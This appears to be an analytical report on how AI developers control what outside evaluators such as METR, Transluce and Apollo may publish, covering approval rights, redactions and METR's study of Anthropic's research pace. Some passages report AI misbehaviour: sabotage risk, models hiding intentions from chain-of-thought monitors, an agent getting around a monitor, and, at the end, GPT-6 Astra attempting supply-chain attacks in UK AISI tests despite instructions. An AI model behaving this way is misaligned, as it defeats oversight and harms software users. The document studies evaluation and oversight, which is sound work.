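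OpenAI received a 61-page report from the exercise, but the two organisations had agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the organisations could not independently disclose those redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

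A detailed account of a monitor's weaknesses could help someone evade it, so OpenAI had an obvious reason for secrecy. The exercise also let OpenAI fix problems, although METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. But a right to redact dangerous details would have protected those secrets without giving OpenAI power over the evaluators' overall judgement. An approval right adds protection mainly when a rival could piece together a secret, such as a product plan, from several harmless remarks. Anthropic later did without that extra protection when it gave METR employee-level access and kept no veto.

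The main objection to an approval right is that it can influence a report even if the developer never refuses consent. An evaluator that knows the developer can reject its report has a reason to leave out a disputed finding or to choose cautious wording that will pass without argument. METR's assurance that it changed no conclusion or tone in response to OpenAI's review does not cover choices it made before submitting the draft.

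No public evidence shows that METR did this in its three reports on OpenAI's models. The closest evidence comes from the Hugging Face investigation, where METR and Redwood acknowledged that fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced their drafting. Evaluators could have that fear about future access even if developers had no veto. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs Humane Intelligence PBC, told Reuters in the story carried by The Indian Express that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

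An evaluator that needs the developer's goodwill for its next project has a reason to be careful about criticizing the developer. A veto strengthens that reason because the developer can also block the report the evaluator has just written. Removing the veto would help, but the evaluator would still depend on the developer for future projects.

### The negotiations of October 2026

Reuters reported on 13 October 2026, citing two sources, that in negotiations over embedded evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, and were still doing so on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have shifted by 8 October.

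The sources are anonymous, and Reuters did not publish a draft contract, but the companies' replies partly support the account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and chose what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models operate and established a working relationship.

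Two days later, Anthropic announced that evaluators at the first of its three levels would do narrowly scoped work and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters reported that SecureBio was at this level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review. A trial period may be sensible for an organisation that is new to handling a developer's secrets, but it also means SecureBio has to criticise Anthropic's work while Anthropic decides whether to move SecureBio to a higher level.

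OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Its terms had been different only months earlier. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT‑5.6 Sol, and in the summer monitoring exercise METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. OpenAI may have been describing the terms it wanted for embedded evaluators, or how it usually used its approval right, but the statement was an incomplete description of its contracts up to then.

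### OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of these organisations have described terms that let OpenAI keep some findings from the public but not veto the whole report.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of prepublication review. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives an advance copy and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

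The word "request" leaves some doubt about who decides. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so OpenAI's management cannot keep them from the board members responsible for safety. Transluce does not describe a right to overrule OpenAI if the dispute remains unresolved.

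The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models, even though it will have access to at least one. If Transluce found that such a model routinely deceived its testers, it could tell the committee but not the public, despite having editorial control over the rest of the report.

Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Unlike the 2025 approval clause, these terms limit the grounds for OpenAI's requests, but they do not guarantee readers enough evidence to check a finding.

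Under a separate rule, Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to attest to this and Apollo cannot find the logs, Apollo cannot publish the claim, but it may report that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's mistake or rumour published, but it also lets OpenAI block true statements that Apollo cannot prove by other means. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such conditions and limits as an essential part of the agreement.

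Less is known about the publication terms for the other two organisations. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but also publish findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

OpenAI can also affect when findings appear. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes responsible disclosure periods among its protocols. In computer security, these are delays that give a company time to fix a flaw before others learn about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for time to fix findings before publication in September. A short delay is reasonable for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but harder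 to defend for a general conclusion about risk.

Critics have focused on OpenAI's control over access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve evaluators' staff, choose which employees they speak to and withhold information. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

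These restrictions also limit what an evaluator can publish, because it cannot report evidence it never receives. Transluce plans to disclose what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers will therefore learn about refused requests, but Transluce may not know to request a document that nobody at OpenAI has mentioned.

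## Reports that the developer can redact but not block

The main alternative to an approval right allows the evaluator to publish whatever it concludes and the developer to remove only material in categories both sides agreed on in advance. The evaluator may also tell readers whether it considers the removals justified.

A developer with only a right to redact has to pick out particular passages and match each one to a category of information that the agreement lets it remove. A finding that fits no category stays in the report. The developer also can't hold up the report by not replying, as it could if it had a right to approve publication.

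Anthropic adopted this design gradually. It first let METR comment on cuts to Anthropic's own text, and a year later it gave up the power to block text that METR wrote.

### The 2025 sabotage report

In mid-2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would commit sabotage, for example by hiding flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models. It judged the risk very low but not negligible. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the nonprofit METR agreed that the risk was low and publicly gave its opinion on the passages Anthropic had cut.

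A small METR team received the draft on 20 August, with the proposed redactions and replacement text. It also saw an unredacted draft of a review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 remained below a capability threshold for autonomy. METR then asked for more detail on five subjects, including how Anthropic checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

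One of these requests led Anthropic to correct parts of its report. METR had sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one it used with OpenAI, and Anthropic had answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. METR published the checklist's questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers, so readers know about the correction only because METR could describe the exchange.

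METR also got permission to look for misstatements by privately interviewing employees who had not seen their employer's answers. It had noticed no substantial inconsistencies by the time it published, but it had interviewed only one person, which is limited evidence for a long list of assurances.

### How METR judged the redactions

Anthropic asked METR to assess the nature and scope of the redactions and to say whether it agreed with the publicly stated reasons for them. Anthropic also asked whether the redactions reasonably balanced its legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency, and whether any were material to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

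METR found the redactions relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains models, how its models differ across generations, and the progress of its internal research. Anthropic cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity, and METR agreed that these reasons applied. METR thought that disclosure would, in each case, have done little for transparency or safety, or would have done harm.

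Anthropic marked every redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this. Readers therefore had an outside organization's assurance that Anthropic had cut nothing from unmarked pages.

The question about materiality was worded too narrowly. It covered only redactions that bore on a disagreement, but a redaction can also hide the basis of an agreement. For example, part of the case for Opus 4's limited abilities was that it had not made a dramatic leap beyond an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The evidence included a redacted estimate of the growth in effective compute, which is the computation that would have been needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. METR also relied on redacted information to accept that the report's reasoning applied to Opus 4.1.

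METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this material. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had shared a compute estimate with METR, and it gave some details of how the two Opus models differed. METR called these the only redactions material to its assessment and considered them appropriate, but acknowledged that it could not directly verify the compute estimates. Readers can tell that part of the verdict depended on figures METR had to take on trust from Anthropic, but not what those figures were.

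Anthropic still had an older kind of control over METR's own text, which it reviewed before publication under a mutual NDA. It made no changes and agreed to link to METR's review as it stood. As with OpenAI, only an informal understanding kept this control from extending to METR's conclusions about risk.

An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's objections, which is a good use of a private draft, but the public cannot compare the two versions. METR (2026) later reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published both its original text and an update, with an appendix showing how its opinion changed after Anthropic promised changes.

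METR kept the section on redactions in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with Claude Opus 4.6. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows a limit of this method. The report under review contained no specific redactions for METR to assess, yet METR still used non-public evidence, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions from a previous review. If a developer leaves a sensitive fact out of its first draft, it has nothing to redact later, and a statement about redactions will not alert readers to the omission.

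### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

In those reviews, METR commented on a document that Anthropic had written. In the pilot behind the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote the main document, which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to approve. The public report is over 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

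METR thus needed the companies' consent for facts, but no longer for the text as a whole. A company could have stopped METR from revealing what share of its agents' work a monitor checked, but not from concluding that monitoring was weak across the industry.

A company could also allow METR to use a fact without naming the company. This suits a report on the state of the industry, since readers can learn that a certain kind of failure occurs without knowing which company it occurred at. It is much less useful to a regulator who wants to know which company to question. With four participants, it also puts the three companies that didn't have the failure under suspicion.

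METR described the weaknesses of its own terms in unusual detail. A company could withdraw silently until it approved its first non-public fact for the report. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could apparently have read METR's findings about it and then left. The four named participants are therefore those that were willing to stay.

Offering such an exit was defensible in a first attempt. No company had an established template for this process, and some might have refused to join if withdrawing would make headlines. METR offered the exit partly to keep good working relationships. But a company with something alarming to hide has the strongest reason to use it, so the report could look reassuring because the worst case is missing. Publishing a list of the companies that signed up before the work began would let readers see whether any had withdrawn, though fewer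 companies might then join.

In one sentence covering the whole report, METR stated that, except where the text notes otherwise, no company had withheld further information important to METR's conclusions. METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. Companies removed some interesting details that supported key claims, and METR did not mention these individually.

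This standard judges a redaction by its importance to METR, which had already seen everything, rather than to readers, who have seen less. For example, an account of an agent getting around a monitor might add nothing to METR's view because METR had five similar cases, but it could have been the only concrete example for a sceptical reader.

METR set a relatively high bar for contesting the companies' cuts, and some of its own omissions did not count as redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out claims it could not solidly defend is ordinary editing, but the missing comparisons are a greater loss because METR was one of the few organisations that had inside access to all four companies and could have made them. METR stood by its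 conclusions and asked that future assessments have clearer standards for what developers should disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic's announcement of 15 October 2026 extended the right to publish from a report on four companies to one about Anthropic alone, where anonymity is impossible. Anthropic wrote that it wanted evaluators to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions", so a bare verdict would fall short of its own aim. Reuters described three levels of evaluator:

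| Level | Work and access | Right to publish | Evaluator named at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge the redactions in public | None |
| Third | Access similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

Anthropic said in September that Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by Accenture, would be its first embedded evaluator. The Indian Express reported that the two were then still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. In October, Anthropic said all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

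Under these levels, evaluators with deeper access have more freedom to publish. Oddly, only entry-level evaluators need permission, although they see the least and so have the least to leak. SecureBio also had some experience with this work, having already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report.

Press accounts differ on what Anthropic may redact. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an early version of the Reuters story, the redactions cover areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, gives much the same list. The later Reuters story instead describes these as things METR cannot see. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*,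 a French account, also presents the three items as limits on access, but adds that Anthropic can require cuts in narrow categories fixed in advance.

Clubic's version is the most detailed, and there may be two overlapping lists. Whether Anthropic redacts a design detail from the report or never shows it to METR matters to readers, because METR can complain that a redaction weakened its case but may not know about a gap left by a detail it never saw.

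Architecture is the best example, because it can bear directly on safety. In its 2025 checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that the model did not perform especially large amounts of computation between one visible piece of text and the next. A model that did could be reasoning in ways its chain of thought would not show. Whether a model can do this depends on its architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds architectural details for fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic adds that Anthropic will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, which leaves that judgment to Anthropic.

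The redaction categories probably cover more than customers, lawyers and architecture. If the October terms governed the METR assessment that Anthropic redacted in November, at least one category must cover commercially sensitive material.

Other METR researchers also cannot see the embedded team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. During the 2025 review, METR at first limited the material to a small group but was later allowed to share information about it with the rest of its core staff. The embedded team's barrier is permanent, so METR's public view of a redaction is in practice the view of the team's six members, and no colleague outside the team can tell them if they have become too forgiving.

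### What METR asked for

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and transparency about redactions and limits on access. METR must have known most of Anthropic's terms by then, so it may have been addressing other developers as well.

METR can publicly question Anthropic's redactions as long as it does not reveal what they conceal. It told Reuters that its report would openly describe "the scope, access, and other limitations" of its work. METR had less freedom in OpenAI's monitoring exercise that summer, when it could not independently disclose redactions.

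METR got only part of what it wanted on timing. Anthropic cannot hold back a report by refusing consent, but the press accounts mention no deadline for Anthropic to finish its redactions.

The terms for interviews are less clear. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. That may lead to many useful conversations, but an engineer who wants to criticise a manager's decision also needs to know that the manager will not find out who spoke. METR could contact employees privately in 2025, so Anthropic has accepted the principle before.

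### The inquiry into Claude agent incidents

Neither side appears to have published the terms of METR's inquiry into incidents involving Claude agents, announced in September 2026. METR's list of its own posts, which runs to 5 November, includes no report from the inquiry. But the list is incomplete, since it omits the Frontier Risk Report, so METR may have published one.

Redaction rights may matter less in such an inquiry than the completeness of the records. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI for their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express, they spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. If they had stopped after two days, they could have missed part of what happened even if nothing in their report was redacted. In July, METR had outlined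 what questions an outside investigation of an AI agent's misbehaviour should answer, what access it might require and how investigators should share the findings. Readers of any report on the Claude incidents will need to know how METR checked that it had all the logs.

### Where the design can fail

How much a developer can redact depends on how the agreement defines the categories of information it may remove. In 2025 METR accepted Anthropic's cuts as commercially sensitive because the details would plausibly benefit competitors. Almost any technical fact about a leading model would pass that test. METR also weighed each cut against the public interest in transparency, but it could only comment, and Anthropic made the final decision. A contract could limit the developer to removing details that an engineer would need to copy a training method. The evaluator could then still report that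 a new method makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor.

A developer that cannot block a report can still make it less useful by delaying it. The pilot's assessment window closed on 16 March 2026, and the public report came out in May. That is quick for 300 pages about four companies, but METR expected the danger it described to grow substantially in the coming months. If a developer spent six more weeks arguing over redactions, the report might describe models that the company had already replaced. It would help to set a fixed deadline after which the evaluator could publish with the disputed passages blacked out.

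Some disputes over redactions will have no satisfactory resolution. Suppose METR calls a redaction unjustified and Anthropic replies that the passage contained a trade secret. METR cannot show the passage, so readers have to decide whom to believe. Transluce can take such a disagreement with OpenAI to a board committee that will see the unredacted findings. The press accounts of Anthropic's terms describe no similar step. An appeal to someone who can read the disputed text would give readers a third opinion without requiring the text to be made public.

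The right to object in public is also weaker if the evaluator is reluctant to use it. METR acknowledged that in the pilot, concern for working relationships affected how readily it contested redactions. An embedded team that shares an office with the company's staff has at least as much reason to avoid a public dispute. METR may therefore disagree with a redaction even if it does not object publicly.

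The number of cuts also matters. When a report has one gap, a reader can follow the rest of the argument and take the evaluator's word for the missing step. Thirty cuts could together remove most of the argument, even if the evaluator judged them case by case, as METR did with the 2025 cuts, and honestly found each one minor. The evaluator would then have to say whether the remaining text still supported the conclusion, which is harder than judging whether each cut was fair.

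A redaction statement also cannot replace evidence that other researchers would have used. Cotra notes, for example, that developers report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. If an evaluator states that it has seen private data and is satisfied that this did not happen, a reader who trusts the evaluator learns something about one model. But other researchers cannot use the data to build a better test, or to find the mistake if the evaluator was wrong.

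## A heavily redacted report: METR on the pace of Anthropic's research, November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, its estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, but the published version kept METR's main conclusions. The report shows what can happen when a developer makes full use of a broad right to redact.

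The question matters for safety because AI that speeds up AI research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone is prepared for them. It is also hard to answer from outside, since a company may use its most capable models internally for months before the public hears of them.

### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wanted to know whether progress at Anthropic had sped up, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether any bottleneck would stop progress from speeding up further.

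On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of what it received. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and historical data on the efficiency of its training methods. It also shared figures for training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, along with staff surveys and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously. METR interviewed about 15 key employees.

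Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics for the same reason. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR also relied on two Anthropic researchers who spent a lot of time collecting data, analysing it and giving feedback. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more about measuring this kind of acceleration, so their help probably prevented mistakes. But it also meant that METR was checking Anthropic's progress partly with material that Anthropic's own staff had prepared.

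### Around twice the earlier rate

METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had apparently made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two.

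Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's number was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR was allowed to mention three recent ones as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and to disclose roughly when their training ended, the last of them in September or October. Those models, which METR could include only because it had private access, made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump.

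The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty in the result. Brinsa notes that it covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this number may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

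Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were less confident that this conclusion held for open-ended work, which is hard to grade.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that AI help had led people to try far more ideas, because each experiment used to take a day or two to set up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees' average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive.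 METR gave those answers very little weight because people voted with emoji reactions, and because an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it was not confident about this.

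### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. For the public version, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that the table and notes in the text cover every redaction important to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

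The table below compares the published findings with what METR, Mowshowitz, Brinsa and an Associated Press story carried by KSL report about the missing material.

| Question | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is progress? | 1.9 times on the benchmark index; "around twice" as METR's overall judgement | More detailed estimates of the acceleration |
| What is causing it? | Training compute ruled out; a guess of about 80% for AI | Some of the evidence METR used to weigh the competing explanations |
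| Can it speed up further? | No significant bottleneck seen for the next 12 months | The analysis of individual bottlenecks |
| What did METR see? | A summary list of the types of data | The detailed description of the data |

These redactions matter more because the report's public evidence is not strong. On the analysis that gave 1.1, the benchmark results alone are compatible with almost no acceleration. METR's judgement of "around twice" must therefore rest partly on other evidence, and much of the best of it is redacted. A sceptical reader can repeat METR's reasoning about the index but cannot learn why METR thought the higher estimates more plausible than the lower ones.

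Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that its full case is stronger than the part it was allowed to make public. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Publishing that evidence might have strengthened METR's case for some readers and weakened it for others. METR acknowledged that its report did not achieve "transparency about evidence", and that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

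The bottleneck finding shows the problem most clearly. The acceleration would be less alarming if a shortage of data or computing power were about to slow Anthropic down, so it matters a great deal whether METR overlooked one. An economist or a researcher at another laboratory might spot such a mistake. METR's own uncertainty is a good reason to want outsiders to check, but they would need the redacted analysis.

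Readers had to trust METR for most of the argument in the November 2026 report, whereas in Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report they had to trust it for only a few missing steps.

### The finding on Anthropic's August risk report

On the same day, METR published a separate review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR had read both the public version and a private one. It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL.

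Brinsa compares the public and private versions. In public, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was also just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

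Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate but left out its uncertainty about that estimate. The uncertainty mattered because a factor of two is presumably close to the early-warning threshold that METR thought the models might already have crossed. Someone who read only the public version would have concluded that Anthropic was safely below two, when the private version indicated that it might be above.

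METR's criticism of the August report is the clearest evidence that Anthropic let it publish an adverse conclusion. The headline finding is harder to classify, because a doubling of the pace is bad news for anyone worried about loss of control but may be good news for investors, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. The criticism doesn't flatter Anthropic in any such way, since it concerns the accuracy of Anthropic's account of its own risks. An approval right like the one in OpenAI's 2025 contracts would have let Anthropic block the criticism.

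Anthropic also allowed METR to publish some of the evidence for this criticism. Readers can compare the private wording with the public wording, but they cannot check the data behind the 1.97 figure or the other non-public information that METR used to judge the actual pace of Anthropic's research.

Readers can't tell from the published numbers whether Anthropic has since crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that it looked to her as if Anthropic already had. If the pace of research has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Whether that crosses a threshold of two times depends on whether the threshold covers all acceleration or only the part that AI causes. Both the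 doubling and the 80% are also very uncertain. Redacted evidence about the causes could narrow that uncertainty.

METR had already objected to Anthropic's evidence on this subject in its review of the February 2026 risk report. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, and had ignored the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do the research entirely by itself. METR accepted that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests. The November study found that such an acceleration had probably happened.

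### The terms of this study

Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from both of METR's November publications, which is much broader than the narrowly defined redactions it promised METR's embedded team on 15 October. The terms probably differ because the study ran under a different agreement. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, called the study "separate" from the embedded evaluators and said the work had begun well before that programme. METR had started on 12 August, a month before Amodei publicly proposed embedding evaluators.

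The two arrangements overlapped for at least the last two weeks of October, but as far as is known, Anthropic did not extend the narrower redaction terms to the older project. The case therefore shows how much a developer may remove when the only condition is that the information is not public, not how narrow the October categories are in practice.

METR's protection was a right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The description of that right does not mention a right to dispute the redactions, although METR's embedded team has one. In 2025, METR said publicly that it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for its redactions. This time, METR quoted Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers, but did not endorse it. Readers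 cannot tell whether METR disagreed, had no right to comment, or preferred not to.

It is also unclear how firmly the agreement protected METR's conclusions. METR wrote that it could "freely share" its highest-level conclusions about risk, and McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence in forming its conclusions. But a conclusion can itself contain non-public information, such as a precise growth rate for an unreleased model. Anthropic allowed "around twice" but restricted the more detailed estimates, and a right to publish conclusions is weaker if the developer can decide how precise they are.

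### The roadmap defence and its critics

McCandlish defended the redactions on the day of publication, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a tradeoff and said he thought Anthropic had made the right call, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

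The roadmap argument is strongest for technical causes. If METR had traced most of the speedup to a particular way of using AI agents in training, a rival could copy the method, and publishing its details would do little for safety. Even a table of numbers could help a competitor if it showed which stage of training had improved most. The argument is much weaker for facts such as how fast the research staff had grown, or how far METR's estimates of the overall acceleration disagreed, which would help outsiders judge METR's conclusion without teaching anyone how to train a model. Anthropic's explanation covers the redactions as a whole, so readers cannot tell how many of them concerned technical causes.

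Commercial and safety reasons also support the same redactions here, so it is hard to know how much each counted. A company that cared only about its lead over rivals would have removed much the same material as one that cared only about slowing the race.

Brinsa complains that the public received the conclusion without the evidence, and received it late. He argues that if AI helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen between an advance inside the company and its disclosure. Redaction seems to have been quick, since METR published a week after the study ended. The larger delay came earlier, because Anthropic's private August report already contained the doubt about the factor of two and the public learned of it only in November.

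Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if the report could not have been released otherwise. He also endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the full report without revealing it to competitors, provided the legislators kept it confidential. Anthropic could voluntarily provide part of the same benefit by showing the unredacted text to a second evaluator or a government institute. The public would still have to trust someone, but it would no longer depend on one team's reading of evidence that the team found ambiguous.

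McCandlish also said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, covering its pace and where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. The analysis could help readers check METR's work if it disclosed some of the redacted evidence or explained why particular items had to stay secret. A second estimate based on the same hidden data would show only whether Anthropic and METR agreed, and McCandlish had already said that many of their conclusions matched.

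## How evaluators' own reports differ from the developers' system-card summaries

When a developer's system card and an evaluator's own report cover the same finding, readers can compare them to see how the developer handles outside findings. There are few other ways to do this without access to the contract or the drafts.

### Who writes each text

In its response to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI said that its system cards contain excerpts from evaluators' reports, agreed on by both sides. In some cases OpenAI writes its own summary instead and shows it to the evaluator before release. OpenAI has "the final say" on what goes into the card, so an evaluator can point out a mistake but cannot insist on a correction.

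OpenAI wrote the system-card summary, and under its supplier clause the evaluator's own report also needed OpenAI's approval. METR noted in its GPT‑5 report that no other report on its website had needed a developer's approval.

OpenAI did not choose the survey option that combines the two routes, in which the developer commits in advance to print an independently written report in its system card without redactions.

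The developer's summary often comes out before the evaluator's own report. OpenAI published the system card for GPT‑6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The UK's AISI had tested the model before release, but its own post is dated 28 September, 25 days later.

System cards also change after publication. OpenAI revised the Astra card three times in September. Six days after the launch, it added the caveat that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

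### UK AISI's tests of GPT‑6 Astra

AI models had recently attempted supply-chain attacks on real open-source projects during security tests, trying to plant malicious code in software that other programs depend on. AISI based its test on these incidents. It gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. The internet was simulated, with other language models generating the responses to Astra's commands.

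OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes the results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes AISI's own post.

| Point | OpenAI's system card, 3 September | AISI's post, 28 September, per Help Net Security |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks under the original instructions | 60 of 499 runs (12%) | 29.2% of runs |
| Attacks after AISI clarified the limits | 2 of 500 runs | "Occasionally" |
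| Earlier models on the same behaviour | No figures | 6.3% for GPT‑5.6 Sol, none for GPT‑5.5 |
| Asking for permission | 81% asked; 27% went ahead after only automated replies | Astra often asked; the earlier models never did |
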